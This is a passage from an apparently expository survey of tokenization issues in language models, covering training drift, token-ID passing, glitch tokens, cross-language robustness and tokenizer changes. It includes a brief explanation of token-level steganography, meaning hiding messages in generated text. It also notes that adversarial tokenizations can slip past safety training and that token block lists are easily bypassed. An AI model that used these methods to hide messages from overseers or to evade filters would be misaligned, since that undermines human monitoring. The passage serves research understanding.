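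A trainer might keep the re-encoded tokens and try to compensate by weighting them differently. Dong and Qin prove that this fails in a simple model with four possible texts: aa, ab, ba and bb. Suppose ba has a probability of 0.3 and bb 0.1, and the model is rewarded for writing ab. If every text is a single token, the update lowers the scores of the other texts in proportion to their probabilities. With a step of size 1, the score of ba falls by 0.3 and that of bb by 0.1, so ba goes from 3 times as likely as bb to 3 × e^(−0.2), or about 2.46 times. If every letter is a token, the update changes the predictions for the first letter and for the letter after a, but not for the letter after b, so ba stays 3 times as likely as bb. Only weights of zero would make the two results agree, and they would mean no training. The proof assumes a separate table of probabilities for each tokenization. A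 neural network uses the same parameters for both, so for networks the only evidence comes from experiments, where all five training formulas that the researchers tried left a large shift.

### Sensitivity and damage

These results don't show that drift ruins training in practice. In their main experiments, Dong and Qin split at least 3% of tokens, nearly 40 times the highest rate of change in their audit. They also mostly tested splitting tokens, whereas real re-encoding usually merges them, and they couldn't find enough places to merge for a proper test.

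One experiment tested whether splitting tokens affects the final result. In each of 18 pairs of training runs on GSM8K, one model trained on the original tokens and the other trained on the same answers with a tenth of the tokens split. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. If splitting had no effect, a result at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the average lead was only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero.

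Before the experiment, the researchers registered a rule to exclude pairs in which the model with the original tokens ended below 10% accuracy. Applying it removes two pairs, both favouring the split tokens, and raises the original tokens' lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. Dong and Qin give more weight to the result for all pairs because the rule removes only cases where the original tokens did badly, which biases the comparison in their favour. The runs were also very noisy. When both models trained on the original tokens and only the order of the data differed, the difference between their final scores had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

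Splitting a tenth of the tokens may do modest harm, but the audit found that fewer than one token in a thousand changed. Drift could do more harm when templates or tool calls also change the text, but these experiments didn't measure that.

### Passing token IDs instead of text

Engineers can avoid the problem by never encoding the model's output a second time. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, calls this principle token-in-token-out. It requires the trainer to evaluate the exact sequence of tokens that the model read and wrote during the attempt.

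*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nvidia that treats token IDs as the main record throughout training. It stores the IDs of each answer with their probabilities and copies the IDs unchanged into the next request. Only new messages, such as a tool's output, go through the encoder.

Miles, a training system from the company RadixArk, does the same for agents that can only exchange text. As RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains, a server sits between the agent and the model:

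1. At the first step, the server applies the chat template and encodes the conversation.
2. When the model answers, the server stores the exact IDs of the prompt and the answer, and it gives the agent the text.
3. At the next step, the agent sends back the whole conversation as text. The server matches it against the stored messages, reuses their IDs, and encodes only what is new.
4. At the end, the trainer receives one continuous sequence, with a mask that excludes the tokens the model did not write.

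The new part still needs the template's markers around it. To get them, Hugging Face applies the template to a dummy conversation twice, with and without a tool result, and keeps the tokens that the result adds. This works only if adding a result leaves all earlier tokens unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families Hugging Face checked. Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty "thinking" block in the last assistant message, and the block disappears once a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this. Joining the new token IDs to the existing ones is safe because the join falls between two special tokens, which never merge.

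Passing token IDs doesn't help when an agent rewrites its own history. Coding agents often replace dozens of old steps with a short summary to save room, so the model continues from a history that differs from the original conversation. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows, which may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

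The matching in Miles's third step can also go wrong. Some agents return slightly altered messages, so RadixArk offers looser ways to compare them. The loosest compares only who wrote a message and its visible text. Tool calls often have no visible text, so two different calls can count as the same message. The trainer may then use genuine IDs from the wrong history and learn from a call that the agent never made.

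*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Tencent model that works in a computer terminal, claims "zero token drift" in the tokens that count towards training, based on 1,402 samples. If the next prompt contains a re-encoded version of an answer, the software puts the original tokens into the training sequence. This corrects the answer, but the model wrote its next answer after reading the re-encoded version, so the context in training still differs from the one it read. The report also credits token passing with reducing the gap between the probabilities computed in use and in training from 0.021 to 0.013. That reduction includes the effect of a second technique, which makes the trainer use the same parts of the network as the original run, so it is unclear how much came from token passing.

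All these methods need access to the token IDs. vLLM has offered an option to return them since version 0.10.2. OpenAI's public interface returns token counts and probabilities but no IDs, according to Microsoft's documentation for its agent-training software. The lack of IDs also limits what customers can check on their bills.

### Watermarks and hidden messages

Some programs have only the text and must rebuild the tokens from it. A watermark detector is one example. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the previous token determines a pseudo-random split of the vocabulary into a green and a red list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. The detector encodes the text, recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and g of T tokens are green, the score is

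z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens with 140 green ones scores 5.7. A threshold of 4 would falsely flag about one in 30,000 ordinary texts.

If re-encoding changes three neighbouring tokens, the detector may misjudge those three and the next one, whose green list depends on the third. Losing four green tokens lowers the score to 5.1, still well above the threshold. Non-canonical output would therefore hardly affect detection at the rates in Dong and Qin's audit, but they used ordinary sampling, and a watermark could change those rates. Deliberate edits are a bigger threat because invisible characters or homoglyphs can change the tokens of every word they appear in. If half of the 200 judgements became random, the expected score would drop to 2.8.

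Steganography, which hides a secret message in innocent-looking text, is far less tolerant of changed tokens. The sender and receiver run the same model and share a rule that assigns a bit to each possible next token. The sender chooses tokens whose bits spell out the secret, and the receiver tokenizes the text and reads the bits. Suppose "T" stands for 0 and "he", after "T", stands for 1. To hide 01, the sender writes "T" + "he", which produces the text "The". If the receiver tokenizes "The" as one token, they read one bit instead of two, and every later bit is in the wrong place. The changed context may also shift the model's predictions.

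A single changed token can thus destroy the rest of the message, so the relevant measure is the share of texts affected rather than the share of tokens. At the audit's highest rate, about one message in 19 would fail, or nearly one in four if messages were five times as long. The sender can prevent this by encoding the finished text before sending it and trying different wording if the tokens don't match the originals. Checking after every few tokens wastes less work, but the last tokens of an unfinished text may still merge with what comes next, so the sender also has to check the complete message.

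## Does a model respond alike to different tokenizations of the same text?

A single changed token can ruin a hidden message, but language models tolerate much larger changes. A chat model usually still understands an English prompt split into unusual tokens, although it makes more mistakes. Performance drops more in many other languages. Even canonical tokens can cause problems if the model hardly ever saw them in training.

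### English prompts in unusual tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on 20 benchmarks. They encoded each prompt canonically and in two other ways. The first split tokens at random into smaller vocabulary entries, so "␣cat" might become "␣c" and "at". The second split the whole text into single characters. The models received no extra training to handle these tokenizations.

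The table shows how much of its ordinary score each model kept, averaged over the 20 benchmarks. The last column gives each model's largest loss on any one benchmark when the text was split into single characters.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | Winograd, from 72.4% to 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | MMLU, from 68.2% to 44.2% |
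| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | ARC-Easy, from 85.4% to 36.4% |

Qwen averaged 90.8%, but its loss varied by task. It lost more than a third of its score on Winograd, where a model must decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, and did no better there than guessing. It lost nothing on DROP, which has questions about a passage of text.

The averages also understate the damage, because guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. ARC-Easy questions normally have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. OLMo kept 43% of its ARC-Easy score, but only 19% of the part above guessing. On Winogrande, another test with two options, Qwen scored 46.0% with canonical tokens and 43.0% with single characters. That counts as 93% retention, although both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

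Finer splits generally reduced performance more. Zheng and colleagues varied how finely the text was split using BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random, and grouped the results by how much longer each new token sequence was than the canonical one. Averaged over tasks, performance fell as the sequences got longer (p = 0.003).

All three models kept more of their score when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option directly. With text split into single characters, OLMo kept 65.4% of its score on short answers and 59.2% on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model recovers as it writes because the canonical tokens it produces become part of its context. They also note that the more accurate models were more robust, but three models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of ability from that of other differences in training.

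### When unusual tokens help

Splitting a word into characters shows the model its spelling, which a single token for the whole word hides. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks where other tokenizations might work better.

| Task | Canonical tokens | Alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
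| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For the first three tasks, the researchers split the text into single characters instead. For arithmetic, they kept groups of three digits but counted them from the right. Llama's tokenizer splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. Counting from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, so the groups correspond to billions, millions, thousands and ones. Grouping from the right nearly doubled the model's accuracy without any training.

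Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected an improvement, and they tested only one model. The gains show that the canonical tokenization isn't always the best input, but they don't show how often another tokenization would be better.

### Instruction tuning as the source

A base model, trained only to continue text, handles unusual tokens much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 requests split into single characters, at most 32% of the words in the replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers.

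To find out which part of this training matters, the researchers fine-tuned the base Llama-3.2-1B several times, changing one thing each time.

| Training examples | Common words in the replies |
|---|---|
| Requests and answers in a chat template | 78.6% |
| The same without a template | 7.0% |
| Answers only, each cut into a "request" and an "answer" | 18.1% |

A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout also worked. The model apparently needs examples that separate the request from the reply with a marker.

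Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model understand the words but mistake the unusual tokens for misspellings. They think the base model continues the text in the same misspelled style, while the tuned model has learned to reply fluently however badly the request is written. In support, they report that the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a word from unusual tokens in 90.8% and 92.0% of cases. They also asked the models which of two words was misspelled, pairing a real misspelling in canonical tokens with a correct word in unusual tokens. The models scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to guessing.

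The second test shows that the models can't distinguish between the two, but not that they detect a mistake in both. The base models' garbled replies are better evidence that they do. The explanation also accounts only for why the replies stay fluent, not for why a tuned model gives more wrong answers.

A model that answers harmless questions well under an unusual tokenization may still fail to refuse harmful ones. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van Den Broeck (2025) found with three models that safety training can fail on tokenizations it never covered. Researchers who scanned 30,000 examples from public safety-training datasets found no prompts with deliberately fragmented words.

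### Twenty-seven languages

English has an advantage in these tests because tokenizers and models are both trained on a lot of English text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extends the comparison to 27 languages, using six benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models. The researchers sampled at random from all possible tokenizations of a text, using five random seeds, and also tested splitting the text into single characters. The table gives the average drop in score as a share of each model's score with ordinary tokenization.

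| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues found that the same Llama model lost about half as much, 12.3%, with random splits in English. The benchmarks and sampling also differed, so language may not account for the whole gap. Larger size helped a little, with the loss on a reading comprehension test falling from 14.6% for Qwen3-4B to 10.8% for Qwen3-14B.

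Random tokenizations lowered all three models' performance more on short answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in English, so a model's own canonical output may not help it recover in other languages.

Unusual tokenizations are normally longer, and length alone might explain the losses. To check this, the researchers repeated a multiple-choice science test with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell in 23 of 24 languages. It fell by 0.1 points in English, 0.2 in Chinese and 7.8 in Hungarian. The average loss was about 3 points, compared with more than 6 for every model when length was unrestricted. The position of token boundaries therefore matters by itself, but much of the loss comes with longer sequences.

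The paper links sensitivity to fragmentation, the number of tokens a language needs per word. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the differences in sensitivity. The published regression compares questions within a language. In English, more fragmented questions were more sensitive, but the association was only about an eighth as strong in Basque and Italian.

A small drop in score can also mean that the tokenizer allows few other ways to split the text. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible tokenizations, compared with about 5 × 10⁵⁹ with Gemma's. Qwen3's score on the science test in Gujarati fell from 54.3% to 52.6%, while Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 56.6%. The researchers left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

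They also tested whether unusual tokens change the models' internal representations. They took each model's final vector for a sentence and searched for the closest vector among sentences in another language, which should belong to the translation. Unusual tokens made the search less accurate for all three models. On this task, the widely used European languages, which had the best results with canonical tokens, lost the most accuracy, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean lost less. A language that holds up well on one task can therefore do badly on another.

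### The same word with a different ID

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *Say Anything but This* that a model can understand a word in any tokenization and still treat two tokenizations of it as different words when editing text. They took news articles of 100 to 600 words, put brackets around 5% of the words (excluding common ones such as "the"), and told models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only the bracketed words. They ran more than 11,000 replacements.

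Sometimes the model replaced the word, sometimes it returned the word with the same ID, and sometimes it returned the same word with different IDs, which Ayoobi and colleagues call a phantom edit. For example, "unbelievable" changed from a single token (66917) to three, "un", "bel" and "ievable" (602, 8145 and 179086), and "HIV" became "H" and "IV". They sort phantom edits into eight types, several of which involve only spaces or line breaks. Phantom edits occurred in models of all sizes.

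The researchers conclude that the model mistakes the new IDs for a new word and so treats the instruction as followed. Their most detailed results, for Gemma3-4B, allow a simpler explanation. In 72.2% of its phantom edits, a single token replaced another single token, typically the same word with or without a space in front. The brackets may cause this. In "in [February]", the word follows a bracket, so its token has no space. If the model drops the brackets and copies the word, February follows a space and normally gets the token that includes one. The ID changes even though the model has simply failed to replace the word.

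Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the IDs that had appeared in phantom edits. The share of phantom edits fell to between 0% and about 5%, and most models left fewer words unchanged. They take this as evidence that the models could do the task all along, but a model that can't write the original word has to write something else, whatever caused the first failure. Marking the words without changing their tokens would be a better test. Cases where one token became several are harder to explain by the brackets, but they were a minority in Gemma3-4B.

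### Tokens the model never learned

A model has a list of numbers called an embedding for each token ID, which it adjusts during training. If an ID almost never appears in the training text, its embedding remains close to meaningless. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes these glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. Such tokens, of which "␣SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known, can lead a model to produce nonsense or unrelated text.

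Under-trained tokens can arise because developers often train the tokenizer and the model on different data. A username that appears thousands of times on one website may get its own token. If the model's training data leaves that website out, the model never learns the token. BPE also keeps intermediate tokens after merging them into longer ones. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "␣TheNitrome" is mostly an intermediate token for "␣TheNitromeFan", so it rarely appears alone.

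A tokenizer that produces a glitch token is working correctly. It gives the same ID every time, and that ID decodes to the right text and matches the reference tokenizer's output, so the tests in the first section would not reveal the problem.

Land and Bartolo look for glitch tokens in the embeddings. Many models have one set of embeddings for input and another for output. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, so the input embedding of an unused token tends towards zero and its small size gives it away. Other models use the same embeddings for both. For these, the researchers average the embeddings of tokens that they know to be unused and call the result u. The distance of a token with embedding e is then

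d = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

A distance near zero means that e points in the same direction as the unused tokens. The researchers then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens and counted a token as a confirmed glitch token if its probability stayed below 1%. To check this shortlist method, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7 and confirmed 191 glitch tokens, 175 of which were on the shortlist.

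Models that share a tokenizer provide good evidence that glitch tokens result from tokens appearing too rarely in the training data. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes glitch tokens to this cause.

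Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens. They found 20 among the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B and 556 among the 128,256 of Llama 3 8B. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a much higher count in *GlitchPatch*. They had ten models repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it, and count its characters, and they call a token a glitch if the model fails any task.

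| Model | Vocabulary | Failed at least one task | Failed to repeat the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% |

These percentages don't show that glitch tokens have become more common. A model can handle a word well and still miscount its letters. Even the repetition tests differ. Tang and colleagues count any inexact copy as a failure, while Land and Bartolo require a probability below 1%. The two Llama models have the same tokenizer, so the difference between them comes from the models.

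Glitch tokens cause errors in ordinary tasks. Five models, tested on 2,000 glitch tokens each, averaged 45.2% accuracy across three tasks: answering questions about a name, copying it, and completing code that contained it. One model described an icon library when given "fort awesome" but a game about building forts when given "fortawesome", which is a single token.

Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens with non-canonical tokenization. They first tried deleting the merges that produce these tokens. This fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B but damaged so many normal tokens that the total share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure".

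Their final method does not change the merges. The ordinary tokenizer runs first, and a program then replaces each glitch token's ID with the IDs of better-learned tokens for the same text. Tests on the model determine the best sequence for each glitch token in advance. This repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and raised accuracy on the name and code tasks to 67.8%. Normal tokens keep their IDs, so text without glitch tokens is unaffected. About 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens have no alternative sequence, and the replacement table has to be rebuilt whenever the model changes. The model also no longer receives the reference tokenizer's IDs for the glitch tokens that are replaced, so an outsider who re-encodes the text to check a log will find mismatches unless the provider publishes the table.

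### Training on varied tokenizations

Developers can also make the model itself less sensitive by training it on several tokenizations of the same text. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly with canonical tokens, but its accuracy was 29.8 points lower with random ones. When the researchers split tokens at random during training, with about one split for every two tokens, the drop was only 0.5 points, and accuracy with canonical tokens did not suffer.

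The splitting method determines which tokenizations the model receives. One method, StochasTok, repeatedly divides a token into two vocabulary entries. If the vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can never produce re + vol + ution, because either first cut would leave a piece outside the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore wrote programs that can draw from all tokenizations with a given number of splits.

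They then searched for the tokenization of each question that was most likely to produce a wrong answer. On these tokenizations, accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 69.6% after training with one of the new methods. The search only tries small changes at each step and keeps the best, so it may miss tokenizations that lower accuracy further. These results also come from small models that only had to choose an answer.

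Giving a model examples in the prompt takes less compute than training it, but helps less. With ten canonically tokenized examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.3% on randomly tokenized science questions. When the examples were also randomly tokenized, it scored 74.0%, still below the 78.1% it scored when both questions and examples were canonically tokenized.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* describes training on several tokenizations as an effective remedy, but its figures are less encouraging. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it on similar questions in 24 languages.

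| Fine-tuning data | Canonical tokens | Random tokens | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies in varied tokenizations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training on copies with varied tokenizations raised accuracy with random tokens by 3.0 points, but training on canonical copies alone raised it by 1.9. The model became better at the questions, including in languages absent from the training data, but it remained about as sensitive to tokenization, with almost the same relative loss as before training.

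The two studies differ in almost everything, including the model, the task and the amount of training. Steger and colleagues also started from a much larger loss, so they had more to recover. They recommend varying the tokenization during fine-tuning as a general rule, whereas Xu and colleagues, who studied prompts that end inside a token, prefer to train with ordinary tokenization and fix the problem when the model is in use.

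Training on varied tokenizations should help with some glitch tokens. Splitting "␣TheNitromeFan" in different ways would sometimes produce the token "␣TheNitrome" and give the model a chance to learn it. But if a token's string never occurs in the training text, no way of splitting the text will produce that token.

### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models have no subword vocabulary. They take the bytes of the text as input, with one ID for each byte value. Unlike byte-level BPE, they never merge bytes, so every text has exactly one encoding. This rules out random splits, phantom edits through resegmentation, and rare tokens for old usernames, and a cut between two characters never falls inside a token.

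The main drawback of processing text as bytes is speed. At OpenAI's average of four bytes per token, a context of 100,000 tokens would become about 400,000 bytes. Land and Bartolo mention designs that reduce the slowdown, either with special layers at the beginning and end of the model or by using more computation on some positions than on others. In 2024, they noted that few developers had adopted these designs. All ten models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026 use BPE.

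The single-character tests don't predict how well a byte-level model would work. Zheng and colleagues gave characters to models trained on whole tokens, so the losses come at least partly from unfamiliar input. A model trained on bytes would not have this disadvantage.

Reading bytes also doesn't solve several problems from earlier sections. Look-alike letters, invisible characters and the two ways of writing é still change the input, and an answer that stops too early can still end inside a character. A chat program still needs reserved IDs or another way to separate messages. Some IDs also remain untrained, because valid UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 byte values. Land and Bartolo found that the IDs for unused bytes were a common source of untrained tokens in existing vocabularies. In a byte-level model, these IDs matter only if the input isn't valid UTF-8.

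## Can one model's tokens stand in for another's?

Most developers train their own vocabulary, so one model's token IDs and counts are valid for another model only if the two share a tokenizer. Even so, programs often count tokens with whichever tokenizer is available, or screen prompts with a small safety model that splits the text differently from the chatbot it protects.

### One text, three vocabularies

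OpenAI lists the tokens that its encodings produce for a long English word, a sum and a Japanese birthday greeting. In the table, a dagger marks a character split across two tokens, and the number in brackets is the token count.

| Text | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| antidisestablishmentarianism | ant · idis · establishment · arian · ism (5) | ant · idis · establish · ment · arian · ism (6) | ant · idis · est · ablishment · arian · ism (6) |
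| 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 · ␣+ · ␣2 · ␣= · ␣4 (5) | 2 · ␣+ · ␣ · 2 · ␣= · ␣ · 4 (7) | same as GPT-4 (7) |
| お誕生日おめでとう | お† · 誕† · 生 · 日† · お† · め† · で · と · う (14) | お · 誕† · 生 · 日 · お · め · で · とう (9) | お · 誕† · 生日 · お · め · で · とう (8) |

In the Japanese word for "birthday", 誕生日, GPT-4o's encoding joins 生 and 日 but leaves 誕 in two parts. 生日 is the Chinese word for "birthday", so the merge probably comes from Chinese text.

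Even when two tokenizers split text into the same pieces, they usually give those pieces different IDs. The fragment "ant" has ID 415 in GPT-3's encoding, 519 in GPT-4's and 493 in GPT-4o's. Single bytes are an exception, so the digit 2 has ID 17 in all three. GPT-4o's ID for "ablishment" is 160388, which doesn't exist in GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 entries. A program that sent this ID to GPT-4 would get an error, but a smaller ID would decode to the wrong text without an error.

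The pre-tokenizer also affects how code and numbers are split. The tokenizers of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o split the line "return 2026" into four tokens (return, ␣, 202, 6), while Qwen3's produces six because it separates every digit.

Token counts vary less for ordinary English sentences. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) counted 18 tokens for Llama 2, 15 for Llama 3 and 16 for Llama 4 in the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." The sentence has twelve words and two punctuation marks, so most of the words must be single tokens.

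Some models share a tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and three newer DeepSeek models gave identical token IDs for 1,400 sentences in seven languages. Their tokenizers differ only in their added special tokens. Model names are a poor guide to which models match. Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, gives the same token counts as the French model Mistral-Nemo, while Llama's tokenizer has changed between generations.

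### Token counts across languages

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues showed that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. That year, Ahia and colleagues showed that customers pay for this difference when providers charge by the token, as *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) recounts.

Arimbur and colleagues measured the gap again with nine public tokenizers. They used 2,009 English sentences with professional translations into the languages of India, 25 combinations of language and script in all. For each language they calculated

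P = tokens in that language / tokens in English,

using the same tokenizer and the same sentences for both. A value of 2 means that the language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, so a fixed token limit holds half as much of it.

| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-Nemo | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
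| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 4.36 | 1.66 | 2.37 | 1.76 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 11.78 | 1.81 |
| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.38 | 1.53 |

The median fell from 4.98 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.82 with GPT-4o's, but Santali's figure rose slightly. The ranking of languages also changes with the tokenizer. Urdu needs fewer tokens than Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but more than six times as many with Sarvam-1's. Mizo is written in Latin letters but needs many tokens with every tokenizer tested, so Latin script alone doesn't guarantee a low token count.

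GPT-4o's vocabulary is about twice the size of GPT-4's, but a larger vocabulary doesn't always narrow the gap in token counts between languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used parity-aware BPE, a training method meant to treat languages more equally, to enlarge a vocabulary from 45,000 to 135,000 entries. The difference in token counts between English and Southeast Asian languages grew by 36%. The method only limits how badly the worst-off language does, so English could still gain more from the new entries than the other languages did.

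Writing an Indian language in Latin letters, as many people do in chat messages, used to save a lot of tokens. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin spelling needs only 25% to 53% as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's, the two spellings need similar numbers of tokens for most languages. With Sarvam-1's, the Latin spelling needs 55% to 86% more tokens for nine of the Indian languages that Arimbur and colleagues tested. Advice on saving tokens with one model may therefore be wrong for another.

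### When a new version changes the tokenizer

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.7 model had an updated tokenizer. The company said that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. The price per token stayed the same.

The software developer Simon Willison checked this with Anthropic's public token counter. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), he reports that one long system prompt rose from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, an increase of 46%, which is outside the announced range. He later compared longer documents, with these results in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026):

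| Document | Opus 4.6's tokenizer | Opus 4.7's tokenizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 |
| The same, Mandarin | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 |
| A Python file of 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 |

(Willison ran the older counts on Sonnet 4.6, which shares its tokenizer with Opus 4.6.)

The Mandarin declaration needed 1.42 times as many tokens as the English one with the old tokenizer, and 1.01 times as many with the new one. The ratio fell because the English text now needs more tokens. The Mandarin text needs as many as before, so Chinese speakers are no better off. Ratios to English can mislead in this way whenever a tokenizer's English count is high. Arimbur and colleagues found the same problem with Sarvam-1, which needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does, so they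 also published ratios to a common English baseline.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many different models, used its own traffic to estimate the increase. Its *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports an increase of 32% to 34% for prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42% to 45% for shorter ones. These figures compare different prompts before and after the change, so Willison's comparisons on identical text are better evidence about the tokenizer itself.

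Anthropic's *Token counting* now gives an increase of roughly 30% in the number of tokens for the same text on newer Claude models. It recommends counting the same request under both the old and new models. This is the only reliable method for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer.

### Length limits, prices and block lists

A program that trims English prompts to 100,000 tokens with Claude's old tokenizer would send about 142,000 tokens to Opus 4.7, going by Willison's figure for the declaration. A 1,000-token limit on answers, if left unchanged, now cuts an English answer off after about 70% of the text it used to allow.

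Token limits advertised by different developers aren't directly comparable either, because two models with the same limit can hold quite different amounts of text. Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, code, digits and emoji. The highest and lowest average numbers of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for digits and emoji.

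They also tested the common rule that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. On the 10,000 most frequent words, the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers averaged closer to 0.6 words per token. On the 5,000 most frequent, Gemini's tokenizer and Claude's old one averaged well above 0.75. Words drawn at random from a dictionary averaged only 0.35 to 0.45, so the rule is especially poor for technical writing.

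Cost estimates have the same weakness. For a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output per chat in English, Arimbur and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees a month in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. With Sarvam 105B, the estimate rises only from about 3,600 rupees in English to 5,100 in Odia. These figures are calculated from list prices and assume that token counts differ between languages as much in support chats as in the translated test sentences. The price per token can also matter more than the tokenizer, since GPT-4o costs about 16 times as much as Sarvam 105B even in English.

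A block list of token IDs also fails when moved to another model, but less visibly. Suppose an operator forbids GPT-3 to produce token 44390, which is "establishment". On GPT-4o, the same list would block whatever token has that ID and still allow "establishment". Translating the list into the new IDs isn't enough, because the new vocabulary may need several tokens for the word, and blocking one such as "est" would also interfere with many harmless words. Even on GPT-3, the ban doesn't cover the version with a leading space or a non-canonical tokenization of the word.

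Glitch tokens depend on a model's training data as well as its tokenizer, so a list made for GPT-NeoX 20B may not apply to OLMo v1.7, even though the two models have the same tokenizer.

### Classifiers with their own tokenizers

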